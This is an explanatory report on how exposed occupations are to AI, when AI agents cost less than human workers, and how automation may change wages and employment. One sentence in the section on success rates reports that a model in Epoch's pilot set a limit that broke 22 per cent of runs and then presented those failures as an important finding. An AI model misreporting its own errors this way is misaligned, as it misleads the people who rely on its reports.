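Data entry keyers are the workers most likely to rank high on any list of exposed occupations. Businesses already automate their main task, which is reading documents and typing in the contents. Customer service representatives are now almost as likely to rank high, although Frey and Osborne thought their chances of being automated were about even. Programmers' rank differs most between lists made before language models and lists made after.

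Yin and Ogut's reweighting includes an occupation's size in the score, so cashiers rank high partly because there are so many of them. Their version also differs from Massenkoff and McCrory's published ranking, which already had customer service representatives second. The reweighted list is useful for finding where most exposed workers are, but less useful to a cashier who wants to know how exposed her own job is.

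Usage scores are unstable too. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, fourteen months apart, 41.8 per cent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute this mainly to changes in who used Claude and for what, since coding tools brought in more programmers. Matching conversations to tasks adds another error. They cite work by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher on ChatGPT, where the classifier assigned more than 15 per cent of chats to editing written documents, a task included in the occupations of only 1.6 per cent of workers. Almost everybody edits something, so a score built this way will exaggerate the exposure of professional editors.

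### Who holds the exposed jobs

Exposed workers are better paid and better educated than unexposed ones. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of US workers with the 30 per cent who have no observed exposure, using survey data from just before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The exposed group earned 47 per cent more on average, and 17.4 per cent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 per cent of the unexposed group. The share of women was 16 percentage points higher in the exposed group. Eloundou and her colleagues also found higher exposure in better-paid jobs and, less strongly, in jobs that require more preparation.

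The link with pay looks much weaker in Microsoft's data, where Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between an occupation's applicability score and its wage. Massenkoff and McCrory compare the most and least exposed workers, and the least exposed group includes many dishwashers and cooks, so almost any group of office workers would earn more. Across all occupations the relationship is looser, because clerks and call-centre staff are highly exposed without being well paid. The many programmers who use Claude also pull exposure towards high wages, and when Yin and Ogut removed the effect of the user base, exposure shifted to large, mid-skilled service and administrative jobs. AI therefore threatens more than the well paid, and anyone planning help for exposed workers should expect many of them to be clerks.

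The difference between the sexes is larger in the international figures that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed. They report that in high-income countries 8.5 per cent of women's jobs are highly exposed, against 3.9 per cent of men's. For all workers the share is 5.5 per cent in high-income countries and 0.4 per cent in low-income ones, where fewer people work in offices. Yet women were only 12 per cent of the respondents in Anthropic's survey. If that is typical of Claude's users, usage scores may understate how much of the work AI could do in jobs that women mostly hold.

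### Do the scores predict anything?

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a well-known study that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily.

The study by Frank and his colleagues is the broadest test of the older AI scores. They obtained monthly counts of unemployment benefit recipients by previous occupation from state unemployment offices, which let them see job losses that don't show up in employment totals when firms replace one worker with another. The best single score, from Arntz and her colleagues, accounted for only 10.7 per cent of the variation in unemployment risk, while all the scores together accounted for 29.1 per cent. Adding the scores to a model that already included skills, education, state and date raised the variation it explained from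 57.9 to 76.2 per cent.

They take this as evidence that each score captures a different part of technology's effect. They may be right, but the combined model includes measures of routine manual work and robots as well as AI, so it may mostly describe what kind of job somebody had. The data also run through 2020, when the pandemic put many face-to-face workers out of a job, and stop before language models came into wide use.

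The evidence for the newer scores is thinner. Massenkoff and McCrory compared theirs with official US projections of employment from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, while the Eloundou score by itself showed no such link. But this only shows that two forecasts agree, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that the official projections have added little to what past trends alone would predict. Yin and Ogut found that the link shrank by 45 per cent when they reweighted the score to the workforce, and that switching between versions of the usage data could nearly double the estimated effect on employment or reverse its sign. So far, Massenkoff and McCrory have found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

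Yu tested a more popular idea, that AI will take over dull and repetitive work. The study compared 754 US occupations on O\*NET ratings of working conditions, including how much people repeat the same motions or tasks and whether a machine sets their pace. Within broad families of jobs, an occupation with a language-model exposure score one standard deviation higher was about 0.1 standard deviations less repetitive, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. With the Felten index, the more exposed jobs were clearly less repetitive.

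More exposed jobs also gave workers more freedom to decide what to do and in what order. This fits the German evidence that planning and analytical jobs score higher for AI exposure than routine ones. It does not show that data entry has low exposure, though, because the ratings combine repetitive movements in a packing plant with repetitive handling of information. Yu suggests that the two kinds of repetition raise different questions but could not measure them separately.

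### What an exposure score cannot tell a worker

Eloundou and her colleagues deliberately defined exposure to include both technology that helps workers and technology that displaces them. Observed exposure partly separates the two by giving automation more weight, but it still doesn't show whether jobs will be lost, because a firm that automates half a job may cut staff or take on twice as many customers.

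Averages also hide how exposure is spread across an occupation's tasks. Kellogg Insight reports that in the long historical data, occupations with high exposure generally grew more slowly, but those where technology reached only a few tasks grew faster, because workers could put their time into the rest. Which tasks are left also matters. Appel and colleagues worked out what would happen if people stopped doing the tasks that Claude already does. Travel agents would lose the complicated planning and keep the ticketing and payments, while property managers would lose the bookkeeping and keep the negotiations. Similar exposure scores could therefore mean a worse job for travel agents and a better one for property managers.

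Exposure scores rate each occupation separately, but a worker who loses a job has to find another. Fan's ratings show that AI affects occupations with similar skills together, so the jobs an office worker could most easily move into are likely to be exposed as well. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly argue that occupations closely linked to highly affected ones may be more exposed than their own scores suggest.

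The theoretical scores also exclude cost. A task counts as exposed if AI would halve the time it takes, regardless of what the firm would pay for the model, the software and someone to check the output. A clerk at a firm with forty invoices a month therefore has the same exposure score as a clerk at a firm with forty thousand.

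## When does AI do a task more cheaply than a person?

A person doing a task costs the employer the hourly wage multiplied by the hours it takes. If AI does the task, the employer pays for the computing and usually for someone to check the output, and to do the task by hand if the output is wrong. This total is the full cost of accepted work, meaning work that is good enough to use, and it can be many times the price of the computing.

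### The break-even wage

Suppose a task takes a person h hours at a wage of w dollars an hour. An AI attempt costs C, a person spends r hours reviewing it, and a share p of attempts succeed. Someone redoes the failures by hand. On average, the AI route costs:

C + w × r + (1 − p) × w × h

Doing everything by hand costs w × h. If we take the cost of redoing failures away from both sides, AI is cheaper when:

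C + w × r < p × w × h

The left side is what the employer pays for every attempt, and the right side is the value of the labour that successful attempts save. Solving for w gives the break-even wage, at which a person and the AI system cost the same:

break-even wage = C / (p × h − r)

AI is cheaper than anyone who earns more than this wage. The formula applies only if p × h, the time the AI saves, is greater than r, the time spent on review. Otherwise, AI is not worth using at any wage.

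For example, an accounts-payable clerk who earns $30 an hour might need 20 minutes to find out why an invoice does not match its order. An AI agent might attempt the same job for $0.60, and the clerk would then need four minutes to check its answer. The table shows the average cost per invoice at two success rates.

| | By hand | AI, 80% succeed | AI, 30% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | – | $0.60 | $0.60 |
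| Review | – | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Doing the work, or redoing failures | $10.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| **Total** | **$10.00** | **$4.60** | **$9.60** |
| Break-even wage | – | $3 an hour | $18 an hour |

At the lower success rate, AI is still 40 cents an invoice cheaper than this clerk. A clerk paid $15 an hour in a cheaper city would cost less than the AI, at $5.00 an invoice against $5.10. If only one attempt in five succeeded, the agent would save an average of four minutes of work per invoice, but reviewing its output would also take four minutes, so it would not be worth using even if computing were free.

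### Why cheaper computing may save little

If computing were free, the cost would fall from $4.60 to $4.00 at the higher success rate, and from $9.60 to $9.00 at the lower one. Halving the review time would save $1.00 in both cases, and so would raising the success rate by ten percentage points. A more expensive model can therefore lower the total cost if it succeeds more often. In this example, ten more successes per hundred attempts are worth up to $1.00 more per attempt to the firm.

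The calculation assumes that the reviewer earns the same as the person who would otherwise do the task. If a manager on $60 an hour has to check the invoices, review costs $4.00 and the totals rise to $6.60 and $11.60, so at the lower success rate the firm would do better without AI. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, that a failed attempt is worthless, and that the firm can use the minutes it saves. If a clerk on a fixed salary just has less to do, the firm saves no money. Finally, the formula holds the wage constant, although competition from AI may push it down.

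Economists who model the whole economy use much the same rule. In the model that Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, set out, a person needs one hour for each task. AI needs an amount of computing k, including retries, and v hours of human review and correction. Firms give a task to AI if k is no more than this cut-off:

k\* = γ × (1 − v) × w / P

Here γ is the efficiency of the AI and P is the price of computing. At the higher success rate, reviewing and redoing the invoice takes an average of eight minutes out of 20, so v is 0.4 and the firm should pay at most 60 per cent of $10, or $6, for the computing. At the lower success rate, v is 0.9 and the firm should pay at most $1.

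In Esposito and Zhang's model, the price of computing rises as firms buy more of it, so whether AI is worthwhile for one firm depends partly on how much computing other firms buy.

### What computing costs in late 2026

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, costs $8 for every million tokens it reads and $40 for every million it writes, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). That is 20 per cent less than OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). At these prices, the $0.60 in the example would pay for an agent to read 50,000 tokens of emails, orders and delivery notes and write 5,000.

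A task costs much more if the model reasons at length. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the company's benchmark (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). Those tasks are difficult, and checking an invoice would not need that much computing. If a firm spent $26.54 on each invoice, the break-even wage would be about $133 an hour, even if four in five attempts succeeded.

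O'Shei concludes that developers should call such a model only when a cheaper one gets stuck, and that it suits work that can run overnight. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". This is probably true of most routine office tasks, because a clerk's time is cheap and an older model may do the task nearly as well.

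How fast older AI abilities get cheaper depends on the measure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, report that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen by 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question when it scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66 per cent a quarter, and slows to 32 per cent two years later.

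Other researchers get much smaller figures when they look at prices across the market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used thousands of benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability, and found that list prices per token for a given capability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The margin of error runs from about 10 to 59 per cent, and these prices did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but had usable data on only 14 of the 87 best-value models, too few to test Epoch's result. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which uses a different method, estimates that quality-adjusted prices fall by about 70 per cent a year.

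These estimates differ partly because Epoch followed the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score, whereas the price indexes cover the whole range of models on sale. Both show that developers rarely cut the price of a model already on the market, and that the savings come from new models that do more for the same money. A firm still using the model it chose in 2025 may be paying almost the same price as it did then. If it switches, it has to check how often the new model succeeds.

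If computing became 13 times cheaper, its cost in the invoice example would fall from $0.60 to about $0.05, but the total would fall only from $4.60 to $4.05. Cheaper computing matters more for long tasks, where an agent may take hundreds of steps.

### The dispute over agents' hourly costs

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the cost of long tasks was growing faster than their length. He used data from METR, a research organisation that gives AI agents software tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the agent's cost of doing a task of that length by the hours a person would need, then compared this hourly rate with a software engineer's $120.

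At their best value, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for o3. Hourly costs rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of 45 minutes and $120 on tasks of two hours. On tasks of an hour and a half, its limit, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer, and still failed half the time. Ord cautioned that METR had only estimated the prices for the OpenAI models, and that the true figures could be several times lower.

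A later reply to Ord, based on METR's records of individual runs, came to the opposite conclusion. Ord's figures came from a chart of the maximum an agent could spend on any one task. An agent's time horizon depends partly on occasional successes at much longer tasks, which need the largest budgets, so Ord's method in effect divided the cost of a four-hour task by about an hour and a half. In METR's records, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10. Successful runs near a model's time horizon typically cost about 3 per cent of what a person would, and this share did not rise as the horizons grew from minutes to hours.

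The reply makes the better case on computing costs because it uses the cost of tasks that agents completed. But among tasks of the same length, agents may succeed mainly on the cheaper ones. Counting failed runs raised the typical cost for some of OpenAI's older reasoning models, though it made little difference for most others. The prices are also estimates based on total token counts, and neither side counted the time people spend checking the work.

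The disagreement matters a good deal for long tasks that AI completes only half the time. Suppose an engineer on $120 an hour has a one-hour task, and an agent attempts it at 3 per cent of that cost, or $3.60. Reviewing the work takes 12 minutes and costs $24, and redoing failures costs an average of $60, so the total with AI is $87.60. If the computing cost ten times as much, the total would be $120, and AI would save nothing.

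A firm could also let the agent try again instead of handing failures to a person. In a rough model, Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, assumed that an agent's chance of success halves with every five hours of task length, that each hour of human work takes 80 steps at about $0.22 each, and that a person costs $150 an hour. The agent keeps trying until it succeeds, and the firm pays a little extra for oversight. The cost per success stays well below the person's for several hours and then rises very quickly:

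| Length of task | Attempts needed, on average | Agent's cost | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 | $43 | $150 |
| 8 hours | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |

No firm would pay for 256 attempts. If it gave up after one and handed the 40-hour task to a person, it would spend about $7,000, roughly $1,000 more than if it had never tried the agent. Splitting the work also lowers the cost. In Stakenborg's model, an agent costs 4.3 times as much as a person on a 24-hour task done in one go, but one to two times as much if the task is split into four to eight pieces. Stakenborg revised the model the next day after a comment from Ord, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that reliability affects the cost of long tasks far more than the price of computing does. The five-hour assumption is also out of date,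 because agents can now handle longer tasks.

METR has since tried to find the budget above which a person delivers more for the money than AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how researchers gave agents up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. People compete at the same task in a public contest, spending about $2,500 for each one per cent improvement. The budget above which people did better ranged from $0 for the weakest agents to $3,300. The best agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent.

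METR did not test the newest models or people working together with AI, and optimising software is very different from clerical work. The result still fits the arithmetic, since agents did best on small jobs.

### How often AI's work is good enough

The success rate in the formula is hard to know in advance. Benchmark scores help only if the test resembles the firm's own work. OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI can operate computer programs, is fairly relevant. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these scores carried over to the invoices as success rates, the newer model would cut the total from $6.03 to $5.34. The time per task would matter only if somebody were waiting.

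Epoch AI tested AI more directly, on its own employees' work, which includes coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Graders used the standards they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October, the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

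Epoch then tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

A score of 65 per cent does not mean that 65 per cent of attempts succeed. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised all the October outputs, which makes the success rate in the formula zero. At that rate, AI would never be worth using on these tasks.

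The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, but a mostly correct draft usually has some value. If f is the time it takes to repair a failed attempt, the AI route costs C + w × r + (1 − p) × w × f. Suppose the agent never gets the invoice completely right, but the clerk can always fix it in six minutes. The total is then $5.60 ($0.60 for computing, $2.00 for review and $3.00 for repairs), compared with $10.00 by hand. AI would remain cheaper until repairs took almost 15 minutes. So AI can cost less than a person even on a task it cannot do alone, as long as its mistakes are quick to find and fix.

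Epoch's tasks are harder than most clerical work, so we can't infer much from the results about jobs like processing invoices. But Epoch's experience shows how quickly AI can become cheaper than a person at a task. Epoch left a basic chart-making task out of the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

### Why automating part of a task often costs less

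Since repairs can be cheap, a firm can use both a person and a machine. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) treat how much to automate as a choice of degree. They argue that each gain in accuracy takes more data, more computing or a larger model than the last, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting to good. The labour saved by each gain does not grow in the same way, so at some point a further improvement costs more than the work it replaces.

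The firm with 200 awkward invoices a month has 2,400 a year, and redoing each one by hand costs $10. The improvement costs in the table are made up, but they rise the way Li and colleagues describe.

| Improvement in success rate | Redoing it saves in a year | Yearly cost of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 90% | $2,400 | $1,000 |
| From 90% to 95% | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| From 95% to 99% | $960 | $8,000 |

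This firm should stop at 90 per cent and have clerks handle the other 240 invoices. A firm ten times as large would save ten times as much at every step, so it should go on to 99 per cent. Both would still have to pay for review unless the AI became reliable enough to need no checking, which would save the smaller firm another $4,800 a year.

Li and colleagues measured how often AI would be cheaper than a person for 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting goods, in 263 US occupations. They asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate the work had to be and estimated how much human time AI would save at each level of accuracy. Individual firms would save money by automating only about 11 per cent of this work, measured by pay, and most of the savings would come from systems that did part of the work and left the rest to people.

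The 11 per cent figure depends on each firm paying to adapt its own system. When Li and colleagues assumed that one provider served every firm with the same task, the share worth automating rose sharply, and the systems did most of the work in the tasks they were used for. Companies already sell language models this way, so 11 per cent is probably too low for office work, as Li and colleagues also expect. Their conclusion that partial automation will often be permanent is less certain for tasks that thousands of firms share, such as matching invoices.

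Firms can also automate only some cases. Suppose 120 of the 200 monthly invoices are simple, and the agent succeeds on 90 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the other 80. Doing everything by hand costs $2,000 a month. Giving the agent all 200 costs $1,360, and giving it only the simple ones costs $1,232. The agent costs more than a person on the other 80, even though its average success rate of 58 per cent is high enough to make it cheaper overall. To get the extra saving, the firm must be able to tell the two kinds apart beforehand.

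### Set-up costs and the size of the firm

None of these totals includes the cost of connecting the agent to the firm's mailbox and accounting system, testing it, or training staff. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the savings over time, discounted because money later is worth less than money now, have to cover this investment.

At the higher success rate, AI saves $5.40 on each awkward invoice. If setting it up costs $20,000, the firm needs about 3,700 of them to recover the money, ignoring discounting. If a fifth of all invoices are awkward, a firm with 40,000 invoices a month would recover the cost in about two weeks, and a firm with 40 a month would need almost 39 years. At the lower success rate, AI saves only 40 cents on each awkward invoice, so the firm would need 50,000 of them.

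A small firm can avoid most of this cost by subscribing to accounting software that already includes an agent, since the provider spreads the cost of development over all its customers. Such software may therefore put a clerk's job at risk in a small office, even if building a system would cost her employer too much to be worthwhile.

### When mistakes are expensive

The reviewer in the example catches every failure, but real reviewers miss some, especially when most of what they check is correct. Suppose the clerk misses one failure in ten. At the higher success rate, two wrong answers get through per hundred invoices, and AI still saves the firm money if each undetected mistake costs less than about $280. At the lower success rate, seven get through and the limit is about $16. These limits assume that a clerk working alone makes no mistakes. If the clerk makes some, only the extra mistakes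 count against AI, and a more accurate AI system would have an advantage.

Some mistakes cost far more than the work itself. Gao and Huang account for this in their measure of which jobs AI could replace. They had four language models rate how well AI could do each of 2,087 work activities and how much harm a failure could cause. If an activity carries a severe risk of litigation, its automation score cannot go above 0.3, however capable the AI is. If a failure could injure or kill somebody, the score is zero.

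The researchers chose the two limits themselves, so their index cannot show how much liability slows automation in practice. The views of the 31 experts they consulted are more informative. On the activities where the models disagreed most about risk, experts in law, ethics and management gave an average rating of 2.86 out of 5, compared with 2.51 from the models. In interviews, the managers described ordinary business losses as a matter of degree, but lawsuits and deaths as a line not to be crossed. A firm that thinks this way may refuse to use AI even where it is cheaper on average.

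Even an accounts-payable clerk's simplest task can cost more when an AI agent does it, because mistakes can be expensive. Confirming a supplier's new bank details takes the clerk a ten-minute phone call, which costs $5. Suppose an agent did it for almost nothing, but in one of every thousand requests it accepted a false change that the clerk would have caught, and the firm lost a $50,000 payment. The average loss would be $50 per request, ten times the cost of the call. The firm would do better to let the agent prepare the change in its records and have the clerk phone the supplier before paying.

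## How does a cheaper substitute change wages and employment in theory?

One employer choosing between a clerk and an AI agent can take the going wage as fixed. But when thousands of employers make the same choice, they change the wage, the price of the work, and the number of people who do it.

### When AI can do the whole job

In the simplest case, AI does everything in a job as well as a person, and nobody has to check the result. The break-even wage is then the cost of the computing that replaces an hour of work. Suppose that cost is $5. An employer who pays clerks $30 an hour could save $25 an hour by switching to AI, and one who doesn't switch will lose business to competitors who do. Clerks can keep their jobs only if they work for $5 or less. If they can earn $20 elsewhere, they will leave, and the occupation will disappear without anyone having worked for $5. A minimum wage of $10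 would have the same effect, because no employer could legally pay $5.

According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), this case depends less on the skill a task takes than on whether somebody can measure the result. Competition pushes the price of measurable work towards the cost of the computing needed to do it, and pay falls with it. Pay for work that nobody can measure rises as the economy grows, but only until somebody finds a way to measure it. For example, a firm that starts scoring every customer call may make its call-centre staff easier to replace.

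Few office jobs fit this case yet, because AI usually takes over some of a worker's tasks and leaves the rest.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The standard model of partial automation, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, treats production as a range of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, so firms need less labour for the same output (the displacement effect). Automation also makes production cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the tasks people still do. This productivity effect can be larger or smaller than the displacement effect.

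The productivity effect depends on how much money automation saves. If AI is far cheaper than a person, prices can fall a lot and sales can grow. If it is only slightly cheaper, workers lose the task and customers gain almost nothing, so mediocre AI can be worse for workers than very good AI.

Firms also invent new tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) show that new tasks always raise the demand for labour and its share of income if people have an advantage over machines in them. They call this the reinstatement effect. From US industry data, they conclude that employment grew more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement sped up, reinstatement weakened and productivity growth slowed.

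New tasks have added a great deal of work over longer periods. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of US workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The estimate does not show that automation created the new jobs, or that the people who lost old jobs got the new ones. AI may also learn some new tasks as soon as firms invent them.

New work also tends to lag behind automation. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an established firm can use AI to answer support tickets almost immediately, because it already has customers and tickets. A founder who uses AI to write a new program still has to test it and find buyers. If firms could expand instantly, automation would not reduce total paid hours. With realistic delays, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.25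 per cent and recover after about seven years.

The history of computing partly supports this. Between 1982 and 1998, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million. In industries more exposed to automation, older firms clearly lost ground in the early 1980s. Later gains at newer firms are too uncertain to show that they offset those losses.

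Even if wages rise, workers may get a smaller share of what the economy produces. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which AI always raises output per worker. The wage falls if AI is a perfect substitute for labour. If AI and labour complement each other, the wage rises, but output rises faster. Suppose a firm's output grows from $100 million to $110 million and its wage bill from $60 million to $62 million. Its workers earn more, but their share falls from 60 to about 56 per cent.

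### How much more will customers buy?

The size of the productivity effect depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose labour is the only cost of a service. AI takes over half the hours at almost no cost, the hourly wage stays the same, and competition passes the saving on to customers, so the price halves. If the elasticity is e, customers buy 2^e times as much. Each unit takes half as many hours of work, so employment becomes:

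0.5 × 2^e

| Elasticity of demand | Purchases compared with before | Employment compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Employment falls if the elasticity of demand is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand* (Bessen, 2018) derives the same rule for any improvement in productivity, and shows that an industry's elasticity can fall from above 1 to below it. It estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth in the United States was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

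During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton rose almost 30-fold, but Americans bought 100 times as much cloth, so the mills hired more people. The broadwoven textile industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports. Bessen explains the change by the different uses people have for cloth. They will pay a lot for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. Once they have enough of both, further price cuts increase sales only a little.

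Bessen's estimates are for goods. Demand for office services may respond differently to price, and the response may vary from one service to another. If bookkeeping cost half as much, many small shops that now do their own books might hire a bookkeeper. But a company has a limited number of invoices to pay, even if processing them costs less. Clerks who work inside a larger firm are in a particularly weak position, because the firm's customers do not buy their work directly. Suppose accounts payable makes up 1 per cent of a manufacturer's costs. Halving that cost lowers the price of the product by 0.5 per cent. Even if the elasticity of demand for the product is 3, sales rise by only about 1.5 per cent, and the firm needs 51 per cent as many accounts-payable clerks as before.

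The formula also assumes that AI is almost free and needs no checking. Suppose an outsourcing firm handles the awkward invoices from the previous section and charges its clients what the work costs. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time cuts the clerk's work on each invoice from 20 minutes to 8, and the price from $10 to $4.60. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time cuts them only to 18 minutes and $9.60. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, the firm needs 28 per cent more clerks with the better agent but 4 per cent fewer with the worse one. The firm keeps all its clerks only if the elasticity is at least about 1.2 with the better agent, or 2.6 with the worse one.

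Another assumption is that people do the same half of any extra work customers order. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops that assumption and simulates a market in which AI workers apply for the same jobs as people. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. About 60 per cent of the lost jobs came from reduced hiring, and the rest from layoffs. With elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in each case, but when firms could grow quickly, it mostly filled new positions instead of replacing people. An elasticity just above 1 may therefore not be enough to protect jobs.

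### Moving to another job or taking a pay cut

When demand for an occupation falls, the effect on pay depends on whether workers can leave. If bookkeepers can easily become payroll clerks, some will, until the two jobs are about equally attractive again. This spreads the loss over more people, including payroll clerks whose own work AI has not touched. If bookkeepers have nowhere else to go, they compete with each other for less work, and the whole loss comes out of their pay.

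Fan measures how the loss divides between pay and employment. In its simplest form, the model gives this rule:

share of the loss that falls on pay = d / (d + s)

Here d measures how strongly employers' demand for an occupation responds to its pay, and s measures how readily workers change occupations when relative pay changes. Fan takes d = 1.34 from earlier research and estimates s from how US workers responded to older kinds of automation between 1980 and 2000. The average s is 3.12, but the effective value for AI is only about 2 because AI affects similar jobs at the same time.

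Suppose AI reduces demand for office workers enough that, if nobody could change jobs, their pay would fall by 10 per cent relative to other workers' pay. The table shows what happens at different values of s.

| How readily workers move | Fall in relative pay | Fall in relative employment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can move (s = 0) | 10% | None |
| Similar jobs are hit together (s = 2) | 4% | 8% |
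| Average mobility (s = 3.12) | 3% | 9% |

An example with four occupations (bookkeepers, payroll clerks, electricians and plumbers) shows the effect of clustering. If AI reduces demand only for bookkeepers, many can become payroll clerks. On Fan's estimates, the resulting pay gap between the two office jobs is only about a fifth of what it would be if nobody moved. If AI reduces demand equally for both office jobs, workers have to retrain for a trade to avoid the pay loss, and the pay gap between the office jobs and the trades is more than half of what it would be if nobody moved.

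Changing occupation helps only some of those affected. Fan calculates that workers would recover about 25 per cent of their relative pay losses from AI by changing occupation. The figure for older automation is lower, at 20 per cent, because it mostly affected manual workers, whose skills are harder to use in other jobs. Changes in employment also absorb less of the shift in demand at first when automation spreads quickly. They absorbed about two-thirds of it when older automation spread gradually, but would initially absorb less than a third if AI reached the same scale by 2030.

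Fan simulated AI's effects on pay by assuming that AI would be as disruptive as the older automation, rather than observing them directly. The simulated losses are relative to other workers' pay, so an office worker's pay could still rise if AI made the whole economy much more productive. However, the model leaves out unemployment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise most theories of automation for comparing the economy before and after a change while ignoring the time people spend out of work in between.

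### Why employers can pay less when other jobs get worse

Fan's model also assumes that every employer has to pay the market rate. In practice, many workers won't quit over a slightly lower wage, because looking for a job takes time and the alternatives may be worse. This gives employers some power to set wages, which economists call monopsony power.

Suppose an office employs ten clerks at $30 an hour and would have to offer $31 to attract another. If it then has to pay everyone $31, the eleventh clerk costs it $41 an hour: her own $31 and an extra dollar for each of the others. The office will therefore not hire her unless her work is worth at least $41. The general rule for the most profitable wage is:

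wage = value of an hour's work × m / (1 + m)

Here m is the percentage of its workers that the employer would eventually lose if it cut pay by one per cent. If an hour's work is worth $40 to the employer and m is 4, the most profitable wage is $32. If AI then reduces hiring at other offices, clerks have fewer other jobs to move to and are less likely to quit over a pay cut, so m falls. If it falls to 2, the most profitable wage drops to $26.67, even though the clerks are as productive as before and their own employer may not use AI.

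AI can also hold pay down more directly, because an employer won't pay more than the break-even wage. This limit makes it harder to protect workers with a minimum wage. In the example, a minimum of $30 would raise the clerks' pay from $26.67, and they would still be profitable to employ because their work is worth $40. But if the break-even wage were $28, the employer would have a reason to replace them with AI at that minimum.

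The theory explains why pay can fall before automation reaches a particular office, but not by how much, which depends on how many clerks would really quit.

### Comparative advantage and scarce computing

So far, people have kept at least some tasks. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues that even if AI became better than people at everything, most people could still have well-paid work because of comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do what they are best at relative to the other things they could do.

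Smith describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because an hour spent typing is an hour he can't spend making deals. The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. If there isn't enough computing power for both, it should go to engineering, and the human doctor should see the patient.

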